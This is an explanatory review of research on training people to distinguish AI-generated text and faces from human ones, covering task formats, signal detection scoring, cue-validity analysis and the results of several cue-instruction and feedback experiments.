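# Training people by feedback to tell machine-generated text and images from human ones

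## The judgement task, the kinds of training and the scoring

Detection training tries to teach people to tell text and images made by computer programs from text written by people and photographs of real faces. Interest in it grew from about 2021, when untrained people were already doing little better than guessing against the best programs. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) describe one practical worry in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, which is that a teacher who is too sure of spotting machine prose may accuse an honest student. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) note in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that faces of people who do not exist have made fake social media accounts more credible, and that some of those accounts then harassed their targets.

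Published results range from no reliable gain to near-perfect scores for some trainees, partly because the studies use different methods. They differ in the tasks they set, in what they call "training", and in how they score answers, so a score of 65% in one study can reflect more or less skill than 65% in another.

### The generators and the tasks

Most of the machine-made items come from three types of program. A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given (the prompt), one word or piece of a word at a time. StyleGAN, a family of face generators from Nvidia, is built by training two networks against each other. One produces face images, and the other learns to tell them from photographs. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, usually guided by a written description, until a picture remains.

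The judge is the person who decides whether a human or a machine made an item. In the simplest task, the judge sees one item and chooses between two answers. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave each judge five passages of about a hundred words, some written by people and some by a language model. The judges rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and the researchers then grouped the four ratings into two categories. Gray and colleagues showed judges one face at a time, for up to ten seconds, and the judges answered "real" or "not real". This single-item format is the closest to daily life, where an essay or a profile picture appears on its own.

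A two-choice task puts one human item and one machine item side by side and asks which is which. A good pair differs in little except its origin. Milička and colleagues took Czech texts from a corpus built for variety of style, fed the first 500 words of each to OpenAI's model GPT-4o with an instruction to continue in the same manner, and set about 100 words of the continuation next to about 100 words of what the human author had really written next. Each judge saw 17 such pairs, plus three that served only to catch people who were not reading. Gray and colleagues matched their pairs of faces by apparent gender and ethnicity, and took the real ones from the collection of Flickr portraits on which their generator, StyleGAN3, had learned. (The photographs were still slightly more saturated in colour than the generated faces. The researchers checked, and found little sign that judges used this.)

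The names of these two tasks are used inconsistently. Gray and colleagues call their one-face task "forced-choice", a term many psychologists keep for the task with pairs. Georgeson warns against this confusion in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a university tutorial on scoring, because a task with one item and two permitted answers is a yes-or-no task and its results need the yes-or-no calculations.

In the remaining format, people judge where a text switches from human to machine writing. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a game. The player reads a passage one sentence at a time, knowing that a human wrote the first sentence. A language model may take over at some later point and write the rest, up to the tenth sentence, but about one passage in ten is entirely human-written. After each sentence, the player either asks for another or says that the machine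 has begun, which ends the round and reveals who wrote each sentence. Identifying the first machine-written sentence earns five points. A late guess earns one point less for each sentence of delay, down to zero, and an early guess earns nothing.

The argument for this format is that people do use language models this way, starting with a human prompt. In Penn Engineering's *In Question*, Ippolito adds that just marking an answer about a whole text right or wrong is a poor way to train people. Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, against 10% for chance, but they stopped somewhere in the machine text in 72.3% of the rounds that contained any. *RoFT* (2020) describes an earlier trial of the same game, in which players found the exact boundary 15.8% of the time and the average guess was about two sentences late. The scores need careful interpretation because late guesses can earn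 points but early ones can't, which rewards waiting. If boundaries fall evenly, a player who always picks the last sentence would average about 1.5 points a round, compared with the 1.31 that Dugan and colleagues give for random guessing and the 2.08 that their players averaged. Some students discovered this strategy, and the researchers had to filter out their answers.

### Five things that go by the name of training

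Cue instruction means telling the judge which features are said to mark machine-made items. Clark and colleagues told one group that repetition and factual errors could help them, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. Cue instruction for faces usually covers artefacts, the local errors a generator leaves in an image. Gray and colleagues showed their trainees six generated faces and pointed out a tooth in the very middle of the mouth, or hair that met the forehead oddly.

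When training consists of labelled examples, judges must work out for themselves which features distinguish real from synthetic items. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, judges start the session with four real and four synthetic faces, all labelled, which they can study for as long as they like.

Side-by-side comparison pairs a human item with a machine item of the same kind, so the differences between them are easier to see. Clark and colleagues did this with two passages that began from the same prompt.

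Correctness feedback means telling judges after each answer whether it was right or wrong, without explaining why. Judges have to infer any lessons, consciously or not, from the series of results.

Long unplanned exposure comes from using language models for months at work or at home. Experimenters can only ask about it afterwards. Milička and colleagues had their judges report how often they worked with artificial intelligence, on an eight-point scale from every day to never. When a study finds a link between heavy use and good detection, the link may reflect the sort of person who becomes a heavy user as much as the use itself.

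Most of the experiments combine these kinds of training, so when the training works, it is impossible to tell which part was responsible. The "examples" training that Clark and colleagues ran had three practice rounds. In each, the judge guessed, learned the right answer and read a short explanation of what had given the text away, so the training combined labelled examples, correctness feedback and cue instruction. Their "comparison" training added pairing to these. Gray and colleagues showed people the artefacts, gave them ten practice faces with feedback, then showed them the artefacts again, all in about five minutes. They report that the training in Nightingale and Farid (2022), *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, also combined a short lesson on artefacts with feedback throughout the test.

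Dugan and colleagues had two groups of students play a game that revealed the true boundary to both. Only one group improved over successive rounds. That group had received a detailed guide to machine errors and earned more course credit for higher scores, while the other had only basic instructions and earned the same credit regardless of score. The comparison suggests that revealing the answers is not enough when players have no reason to care, but it cannot separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive.

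The Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues most cleanly isolates a single component of training. They randomly assigned judges to receive either feedback on whether their answers were correct or no feedback, and explained no cues to anyone. However, the feedback screen showed the true origin of both texts, so each round of feedback also gave the judge a labelled pair. This is probably unavoidable, because telling someone which of two texts a machine wrote gives them an example.

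### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

The scoring starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of machine-made items that the judge correctly calls machine-made. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human-made items (or real photographs) that the judge wrongly calls machine-made. Scoring needs both because a hit rate of 80% may reflect skill or a habit of calling nearly everything machine-made, and the hit rate alone cannot show which.

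Signal detection theory combines these rates into one number for skill and another for the judge's tendency to answer "machine". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some impression of how machine-like it is. Machine-made items give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary enough that the ranges for machine-made and human-made items overlap. The judge answers "machine" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the overlap shrinks.

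To get from the two rates to the distance between the two spreads one needs the function z. It converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of a bell curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale: going from 50% to 60% is a move of only 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% is a move of about 1.1. The two measures are then

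d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′ (read "d-prime"), is sensitivity: the distance between the average impression from machine-made items and the average impression from human-made ones, in standard deviations. Zero means the judge cannot separate them at all. The second, c, is the criterion, the judge's leaning towards one answer. It is zero for a judge who favours neither, positive for one who leans towards "human" or "real", and negative for one who leans towards "machine". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

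Two invented judges show why the conversion is worth the bother. Both take a balanced test, half human items and half machine ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 70% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 40% | 10% |
| Correct overall | 65% | 65% |
| z(H) | 0.52 | −0.25 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −1.28 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, c | −0.14 | 0.77 |

On a balanced test the percentage correct is 50 plus half the gap between H and F, so both judges, with gaps of 30 points, score 65%. But judge B separates the items better, because the 30 points from 10% to 40% span a greater distance along the bell curve's horizontal axis than the 30 points from 40% to 70%. B loses accuracy by hardly ever answering "machine". If B moved the threshold to the neutral point, the score would rise to about 70%, while A, who is already close to neutral, would stay at 65%. In general,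 the stronger the leaning, the more the percentage correct understates what the judge can do. Georgeson makes the same point with imaginary doctors and an imaginary tumour-detecting machine, each right 80% of the time. The doctors have a d′ of 1.68, and the machine, which leans heavily towards "tumour", has a d′ of 2.36.

This matters because a lesson on the signs of machine origin can change either number. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short session appeared to make people better at catching synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones. Reporting only the hits would have made the training look like a plain success. How much a false alarm matters in practice also depends on prevalence, the share of items in actual use that are machine-made.

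d′ is independent of leaning only if both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test these assumptions with plain yes-or-no answers, and that equal width is the less likely of the two to hold. The difference between 0.78 and 1.03 therefore depends on assumptions that may be wrong. In short tests, a judge who sees only a few items will often have a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers then have to adjust the counts, for instance by adding half a hit and half a false alarm before working out the rates.

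### Why pairs help, and what a score below half means

In a two-choice task the judge needs no threshold, only to compare two impressions and pick the stronger. Even a person who thinks everything looks human must pick one, so a general leaning towards "human" or "machine" doesn't affect the choice. The method removes most response bias but not all, because a judge can still prefer the left or the right of the screen. Gray and colleagues placed the faces at random to keep side and origin unrelated.

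A pair also carries more information than a single item, so the same sensitivity produces a higher score on pairs, and percentages from the two formats should not be compared directly. Under the equal-spread assumption, d′ on pairs is √2 times z of the proportion correct, so judge A should get about 71% of pairs right and judge B about 77%. Conversely, a score of 65% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.54 on pairs, but about 0.77 on single items for a judge with no leaning.

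Chance on either format is 50%, and leaning towards one answer cannot by itself pull a judge below that on a balanced test. Someone who ignores the items and calls 90% of each kind human has an H and an F of 10%, and scores 50%. The hit rate alone, however, can fall all the way to zero. Gray and colleagues tested untrained super-recognisers, people with exceptional scores on tests of face recognition, who caught only 41% of synthetic faces. Their d′ of 0.02, practically zero, means that they could not tell the faces apart, and their c of 0.32 means that they leaned towards "real".

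To score reliably below 50% overall, a judge must call human items machine-made more often than machine ones, which requires some information about which is which. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people recognised 62% of real images as real but only 20% of the ChatGPT-made ones as synthetic, for 41% correct overall. H is therefore 20% and F is 38%, which gives a d′ of about −0.54 and a strong leaning towards "real". These judges responded to some difference between the two kinds of image but misread which kind it indicated.

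Stanislaw and Todorov name two more mundane causes of negative scores, luck and people mixing up the answers, which have to be ruled out first. Luck can easily explain one person's negative score, since someone who guesses at 17 pairs will get seven or fewer right nearly a third of the time. It is a poor explanation for a whole group's score, and the ordinary untrained judges whom Gray and colleagues tested on pairs averaged 42% in two samples of more than fifty people each, which is too far below half to be luck.

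A group that scores 42% would score 58% if everyone in it reversed every answer, so its answers contain as much information as those of a group that scores 58%. Training that raises such a group to 50% has corrected the way its members misread what they see, but may not have taught them to see anything new.

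## Why untrained judges score near or below chance

Judges who score well below half are misreading a real difference between the items. Those who score exactly half may be doing the same, but the score alone can't show it. To find out what went wrong, researchers compare the features people rely on with the features that actually indicate machine origin.

### The lens model

The framework for this comparison is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. Judges cannot observe where an item came from, so they have to infer it from features, or cues, such as smooth skin or a repeated phrase. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts origin. Cue use is how much weight the judge gives the cue, and in which direction. People judge well when they rely on valid cues, interpret them in the right direction and ignore the rest.

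Suppose that very even skin appears in 70% of generated faces and 30% of photographs, and that a test contains equal numbers of both. A judge who calls only even-skinned faces machine-made has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, and so scores 70% (a d′ of 1.05). A judge who takes even skin as the sign of a real person scores 30% (a d′ of −1.05), despite seeing the skin equally well. The second judge only needs to reverse the rule, and correctness feedback should make that obvious fairly soon, since about seven in ten answers will be wrong. A judge who ignores skin scores 50% and has a harder task, because being told "wrong" half the time doesn't show which feature to use.

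Real judges use many cues at once, and a cue read backwards can cancel out one read correctly. For example, a judge might rely on even skin and a second, unrelated cue that is just as valid. If the judge reads skin correctly and the other cue backwards, gives them equal weight, and guesses when the two readings conflict, the judge will score exactly 50%. That is the same score as random guessing would be expected to produce, even though the judge has noticed two useful cues.

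### Faces that look more real than photographs

The best-known use of the lens model on generated faces is *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), in which Miller, Steward and colleagues began by reanalysing answers that Nightingale and Farid had collected from 315 people about StyleGAN2 faces and photographs of real ones. People called generated faces and photographs human equally often, about half the time, when the faces were not White. But they called 69.5% of the generated White faces human, compared with only 52.2% of the photographs of White faces. A likely reason is that about 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White.

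Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new judges, all White US residents. Each judge saw 50 generated faces and 50 photographs, one at a time. The researchers left out faces with obvious artefacts, reasoning that a fraudster would too. The judges called 65.9% of the generated faces human and 51.1% of the photographs, which gave an average d′ of −0.49. The researchers named this effect AI hyperrealism. The three faces that judges most often took for human were all generated, and the judges who misclassified the most generated faces were also the most confident. Gray and colleagues found that untrained super-recognisers could not tell generated faces from real ones either, so skill at recognising people may not protect against this effect.

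To find the cause, Miller and colleagues asked another 610 people to each rate the same faces on one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry or familiarity. These raters did not know that any of the faces were generated, so their ideas about what fakes look like could not affect their ratings. The researchers could then check which qualities differed between real and generated faces, and which had influenced the judges in the earlier experiment.

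The judges interpreted attractiveness, symmetry and consistent lighting correctly. They made no use of averageness, image quality or expressiveness, although all three differed between generated and real faces. The generated faces also looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the photographs, but the judges took each of these qualities as a sign of a real person. Together these three misread cues, mainly proportion, shifted judgements in the wrong direction by 0.67 on a standardised scale, while the correctly interpreted ones shifted them in the right direction by only 0.37.

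Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with face-space theory, which places each face by how far it departs from an average face at the centre. Most real faces lie fairly near the centre, and distinctive ones lie further out. Image generators learn from huge collections of photographs, and they learn widely shared patterns best. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* says that a generator composes a typical face, so its output tends towards the statistical average.

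A face near the centre resembles many others, so it seems familiar even to someone who has never seen it. It is also hard to remember because it is easily confused with similar faces. In ordinary life, familiarity is decent evidence that one has met the person, so judges may take it as a sign that a face is real. A judge who expects a fake to look odd will also find nothing odd in a well-proportioned, forgettable face. This seems to plausibly explain the mistake, but the experiment measured only which way each quality swayed the judges, not their reasons.

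The images contained the information needed for good judgements. A computer program that Miller and colleagues trained on the 14 sets of ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly. That figure is probably too high a target for a trained person, because the program used averages from about twenty raters for each quality, and a single judge's impression is much noisier.

Later studies suggest that hyperrealism depends on the generator and on how researchers prepare the images. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) cropped faces from a commercial generator and matching photographs to greyscale ovals. The 54 participants classified about 65% of each kind correctly, with no bias toward answering "real" or "generated". People also remembered the generated faces better, recognising 73% of them against 67% of the real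 ones. This contrasts with the low memorability reported in the StyleGAN2 study, but raters in that study judged how memorable a face seemed and did not take a memory test. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, judges also scored above chance on faces from the diffusion generator Adobe Firefly after studying labelled examples.

### The rules people apply to self-descriptions

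A year before the hyperrealism study, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) found similar misreadings in text in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They collected short self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and users of a dating site, and adapted the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write similar ones. In their three main experiments, 4,000 people each judged 12 or 16 descriptions, half of them machine-made, and were right 50 to 52% of the time. A cash bonus for accuracy made no difference. Half of the people judging freelancers' profiles were told whether their answers were correct, which made no difference either, but twelve profiles gave them little time to learn from the feedback.

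The judges agreed with one another slightly more than they would by chance, which suggests that they shared some rules. To find these rules, Jakesch and colleagues measured features of each description and estimated how each feature changed the odds that judges suspected a machine and the odds that a machine had written the text. A separate group of readers labeled the descriptions for nonsense, repetition and grammatical errors.

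| Feature of the description | Change in odds that judges suspected a machine | Change in odds that a machine wrote it | How judges read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% | Correctly |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% | Correctly |
| Grammatical errors | +5% | −15% | Backwards |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% | Backwards |
| Long words | +3% | −22% | Backwards |
| Contractions ("I'm") | −5% | +13% | Backwards |
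| Words about family | −9% | No reliable change | As a sign of a human, without basis |

The models had learned from real profiles, so they wrote "I'm" and mentioned having children, as people do. Many of these rules would make sense if machines wrote stiffly, used long words and never mentioned family. Milička and colleagues later found that their Czech judges had similarly mistaken ideas about readability.

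The cues that people read correctly were weak. A rule that flagged a profile if at least a third of its readers had called it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with the judges' 51.7%. The judges would therefore have gained only about seven percentage points by dropping every bad rule, unless they had also learned to reverse how they read cues such as rare word pairs.

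Shared rules also make people predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles judges would take for human. The programs were right only about 58% of the time on new profiles, but that was enough to help a deceiver. The researchers generated a large number of profiles, kept the 20% that the programs rated most likely to pass as human, and showed a sample to new judges. The judges called 65.7% of these profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by real people. The gain came entirely from choosing among the language models' outputs. Such selection can also make a harmless mistake harmful. If a deceiver favours profiles that mention family, family words become a sign of machine origin, but judges take them as a sign of a human writer.

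Both studies used older models, so the particular cues they identified may no longer hold. GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote nonsense and repeated themselves far more than their successors do, and StyleGAN2 could not follow a written description. The method of comparing a cue's validity with its use still applies.

### Untrained scores in 2025 and 2026

For text, untrained judges mostly score close to chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news items by human authors and six language models, and their average ratings of the two kinds differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people identified 58.6% of machine-written fake news as machine-written, but only 44.6% of machine-written true news. They seem to take falsehood as a sign that a machine wrote the text, which makes accurate machine text hard to detect. Both studies included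 GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their results do not show how well people would do against the newest systems.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that gave 34 estimates of accuracy. Only eight were reliably above 50%: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. One was reliably below 50%. The count somewhat understates how often judges beat chance on text, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of judges rather than the number of judgements. For example, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their results are not among the eight. It is reasonable not to generalise from two raters, but that doesn't mean they were guessing.

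Genre and language both seem to affect accuracy, though their effects are hard to separate. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether short narratives were written by a human or a machine 66% of the time, while trainee teachers judging school essays scored 49.9% and consumers judging restaurant reviews scored 53.2%. University instructors identified only 28% of machine translations from English into Arabic, but there were just 20 instructors, and the figure covers only machine translations, so it may reflect a habit of answering "human". For poetry, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 46.6%, from readers who also preferred the rhythm of the machine's poems. The studies used different texts and generators as well as different languages, so the Hungarian result does not show that machine-generated text is easier to detect in Hungarian.

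Accuracy also depends on whether people know to look for a machine. In one small experiment in Ramos's review, people who knew their chat partner might be a machine were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no warning. Participants in most detection studies are told to look for machines, so the results may overstate how often people would notice one unprompted.

Results for images vary much more. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76% of generated images and 74% of photographs, but accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%. The average therefore depends heavily on which images a researcher chooses. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult images from the generator Midjourney, and his 165 users scored 54%.

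The biggest exception to the near-chance pattern is Kim and Kim's (2026) *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, a study of 1,664 adults. ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 each wrote descriptions of portraits from the Flickr collection and generated new faces from those descriptions. Participants saw one image at a time and were right 85.2% of the time. Those using phones identified 80% of the ChatGPT faces and 88% of the Imagen faces as generated. Yet in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants identified only about 20% of ChatGPT's imitations of photographs from the same collection.

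Some of this gap probably comes from retouching. The study that reported the 20% figure adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each generated face to match its photograph. Kim and Kim made no such corrections, and their phone users did better if they reported looking at texture or a painting-like appearance, both of which retouching could easily hide. Their volunteers also came through social media to play a game with a score at the end, so they may have been unusually keen. All of them first practised on four faces and were told whether their answers were correct, which is very little training.

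Although the average was high, scores also fell steeply with age. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report from the same data that people in their twenties scored 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%. The older judges were worse at telling the two kinds of image apart, not simply more trusting or more suspicious, since the average criterion stayed near zero at every age.

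### Three reasons for a poor score

A judge may fail because the items contain no difference that a person could use, in which case training cannot help. An accurate detection program does not prove that people could learn the same task, because the program can use differences that readers cannot, such as the frequencies of thousands of words across a long text.

In other cases a usable difference exists but the judge has not noticed it, as when the judges in Miller and colleagues' study ignored averageness. Training then has to direct people's attention to the difference, through cue instruction or side-by-side comparison, or give them enough labelled examples to find it themselves.

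A judge may also notice the difference but misread it, as people did with well-proportioned faces and with grammatical errors in profiles. Telling judges only whether each answer was right may be enough to fix this, because they already perceive the cue.

Unlike a score well below half, a score of 50% fits any of the three reasons, or a mixture of them. Checking whether anyone or anything else succeeds on the same items can narrow them down. Kim, Kim and colleagues gave nearly all of their portraits to 19 AI models that can interpret images. The models scored between 58% and 93%, and the best of them beat the average for people in their twenties. The portraits therefore contain detectable differences, so when someone in their sixties does poorly on them, the reason lies elsewhere. It might be weaker eyesight, which feedback would not correct. The results for the news items in *Can Humans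 Tell?* are harder to interpret, because judges who fail to separate two kinds of text may have missed a difference, or there may have been none to find.

These reasons can occur together, and then the validity of the cues limits what training can achieve. People misread several cues in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 profiles, but the cues they read correctly could have given them only about 59% accuracy. Judges had far more room to improve on the StyleGAN2 faces, where they scored about 43% although the visible qualities of the images were enough to classify nearly all of them.

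## Teaching judges which signs to look for

The most direct way to help judges with a cue they miss or misread is to teach them about it before the test, but the lesson can only be as good as the cues chosen for it.

### Three short lessons on GPT-3's prose

The best-documented early test with text, by Clark and colleagues in 2021, is now mainly of historical interest because the machine passages came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The researchers collected 50 human-written stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes, and had each model write 50 texts of each kind. The models first received three human-written samples of the genre to imitate. Every story began "Once upon a time". The models continued each news article from a real headline and first sentence, and each recipe from a real title and list of ingredients.

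The researchers recruited 780 untrained judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Those who saw GPT-2's texts were right 57.9% of the time, and those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9% of the time. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% with GPT-2 to 48% with GPT-3. The GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, and they were about as confident as the GPT-2 groups.

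Clark and colleagues also asked the judges to explain their answers, and sorted 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 groups. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, 25% concerned content, and 28% concerned the judges' beliefs about what machines can do. One judge took a missing Oxford comma as a sign of a human author, reasoning that a computer would have included it. Another thought love was a subject "which robots know nothing about". Different judges cited the same features, including formality and spelling mistakes, for opposite verdicts, and their answers agreed barely more often than expected by chance. The judges therefore shared no strong misreading of the signs that a lesson could simply reverse.

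Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new judges one of three lessons before the same GPT-3 test, with 130 judges for each combination of lesson and genre. The lessons were written instructions, three examples with explanations, and the same three examples paired with passages from the other source (human or machine). The researchers had based the instructions on earlier research and a pilot study of 33 people, in which the most accurate judges paid attention to repetition and were less likely to mention style.

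| Lesson | Correct overall | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

(The hit rates and the last column are averages over the three genres. The false-alarm rates follow from the hit rates and the share of "human" answers, assuming that judges saw equal numbers of human and machine texts.)

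Only the examples produced a statistically reliable gain, and it was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation of the judges' scores. The gain was 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but it was not statistically reliable within any single genre. The comparison lesson raised the hit rate as much as the examples did, but it also raised false alarms by about ten percentage points, so it mostly made judges answer "machine" more often.

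The examples did change what judges paid attention to. In a second sample of 150 explanations, from judges who had taken this lesson, the share of reasons about content doubled to 50%, while the share about form fell to 33% and the share about the limits of machines to 18%. Clark and colleagues suggest that the sample stories may have corrected a belief that machines cannot be creative. Content was probably a better guide than form, since GPT-3 already wrote fluent sentences, but focusing on it raised accuracy by only about five points. A hundred words of GPT-3 text may have contained few errors that a quick reader could find.

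The lesson may also have been too short. It had only three examples, and people paid a fixed fee per task have a reason to hurry. Clark and colleagues mention an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues (2020) in which trained judges detected text from a version of GPT-2 71.4% of the time, although the texts and task were too different for a direct comparison. Longer training on GPT-3 text might have improved scores, but it would still have taught judges the faults of that model. One explanation in the examples lesson, for instance, was that a story repeated itself and didn't seem to go anywhere.

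### Ten signs of a generated face

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*. They objected that Nightingale and Farid had not assigned people at random to the trained and untrained groups, so the groups might have differed in other ways. They therefore assigned 280 people at random to one of four groups. Everyone judged 20 faces, one at a time, from a pool of 50 photographs and 50 StyleGAN2 faces. The researchers did not remove bad images from the generated faces.

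One group first looked at 20 generated faces, labelled as such. A second group learned ten signs of a generated face, including mismatched earrings, strange fabric and background colours that bled into the person. Each sign came with a short description and two example faces. A third group had the same lesson and saw the list of signs under every face during the test. The control group ranked greeting messages so that it also had a task before the test.

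| Group | Correct overall | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 60% | 52% | 32% |
| Labelled generated faces | 61% | 62% | 40% |
| Ten signs | 64% | 62% | 34% |
| Ten signs with reminders | 64% | 69% | 40% |

The groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy or in d′. But Bray and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a moderate effect, not a small one, so the ten signs may have raised accuracy by four or five points. Gray and colleagues give the control group's accuracy as 51%, but that figure covers only the generated faces. Treating it as the overall score would turn a gain of under five points into one of about thirteen. The clearest change was in how often people called a face generated. On average, about ten of the 20 faces were generated. The control group called 8.4 of the 20 generated, and the group with reminders called 10.9.

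Showing judges only labelled generated faces raised hits by ten points and false alarms by almost nine. With no labelled photographs for comparison, these judges may have learned that generated faces can look ordinary but not how they differ from real ones.

The ten signs also varied greatly in accuracy. When judges called a face generated because of mismatched earrings, they were right about eight times for every time they were wrong. The ratio was about five to one for strange fabric, four to one for mismatched glasses and two to one for bleeding colours. But the people who had learned these four signs used them in only 27% of their answers, probably because many faces do not show them. Judges most often cited accessories that made no sense, and when they did, they were wrong almost as often as they were right. A shorter list might therefore have worked better, although it would not have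 helped with faces that had no earrings or glasses.

Hints worked better in a newer, larger experiment that used many kinds of images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five lessons or to none, and showed each person ten generated images and five photographs. Untrained people identified 61% of the generated images. Five written hints about signs such as merged fingers, glossy skin and impossible reflections raised this to 69%, and the same hints with an example image for each raised it to 74%.

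Another group practised on five generated images and five photographs with correctness feedback but no hints, and caught 60%, no better than the untrained group. The practice images were much like those shown with the hints, so explaining the errors seems to have made the difference. But that doesn't fully account for the results. Geissler and colleagues also turned the same hints and images into a game in which people searched for each error against the clock, and players caught 66%, which was not reliably better than no training. It is unclear why they learned less, but the time limit may have distracted them, or the gains from hints may depend heavily on presentation.

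The hints with example images may also have made people worse at recognising real photographs. People without training recognised 84% of them, compared with 80% for people who took this lesson. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive and could not rule out a drop of up to nine percentage points. Overall accuracy, with real and generated images weighted equally, rose from about 73% to 77%. Two weeks later, none of the trained groups was reliably better than the untrained group at identifying generated images.

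### A five-minute lesson for super-recognisers

Some people may make better use of a lesson than others, and super-recognisers are the obvious candidates when the lesson is about faces. Gray and colleagues required their super-recognisers to have scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on each of three tests of recognising or matching faces. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in forty reaches that level on any one test. Those who had taken a fourth test also needed to have scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above its mean.

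The test used 80 photographs and 80 StyleGAN3 faces, none with hats, glasses or hands over the face. Separate groups took the test with and without the five-minute lesson on artefacts, which included practice with feedback. Other groups did the two-choice task, again either with or without the lesson. The typical judges in the table came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

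| Judges | d′, single faces | Criterion c, single faces | Hit rate, single faces | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, untrained | −0.49 | 0.34 | 31% | 42% |
| Typical, trained | −0.07 | 0.00 | 51% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 0.02 | 0.32 | 41% | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% | 64% |

On single faces, the typical judges' hit rate rose by 20 points, but their d′ rose only to about zero. After the lesson, they labelled about half of the generated faces and about half of the photographs as generated. The lesson removed most of their tendency to mistake generated faces for real ones and photographs for fakes, but they still could not tell the two apart.

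The super-recognisers improved from chance to modest skill, with a d′ of 0.74, which corresponds to about 64% correct for a judge who favours neither answer. Both groups also stopped favouring the answer "real", but that cannot explain the gain in d′ or the gains on pairs.

The gains on pairs were smaller, however. Sensitivity rose by about 0.39 for super-recognisers and 0.22 for typical judges, compared with 0.71 and 0.42 on single faces. This may be because people practised only on single faces during the lesson, or just because different people took each test.

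Gray and colleagues also checked whether the lesson helped only with a few obviously flawed faces. In the single-face task, the lesson raised detection by at least ten points for 55 of the 80 generated faces among super-recognisers and 47 among typical judges. These counts overstate how widely the lesson applied, because people who become less inclined to answer "real" will catch more of almost any set of fakes. In the task with pairs of faces, the counts fell to 40 and 30, and the lesson lowered accuracy on 20 pairs for super-recognisers and 28 for typical judges.

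Gray and colleagues recruited trained and untrained judges separately, so differences between the samples could have affected the results. Greater natural talent probably does not explain why trained super-recognisers did better, since they had scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the face tests. Extra care is a more plausible explanation, because trained judges took nearly twice as long over each face. Typical judges took 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 without, and super-recognisers took 4.3 and 2.2. Slower super-recognisers were no more accurate than faster ones, but among trained typical judges the slower ones did somewhat better.

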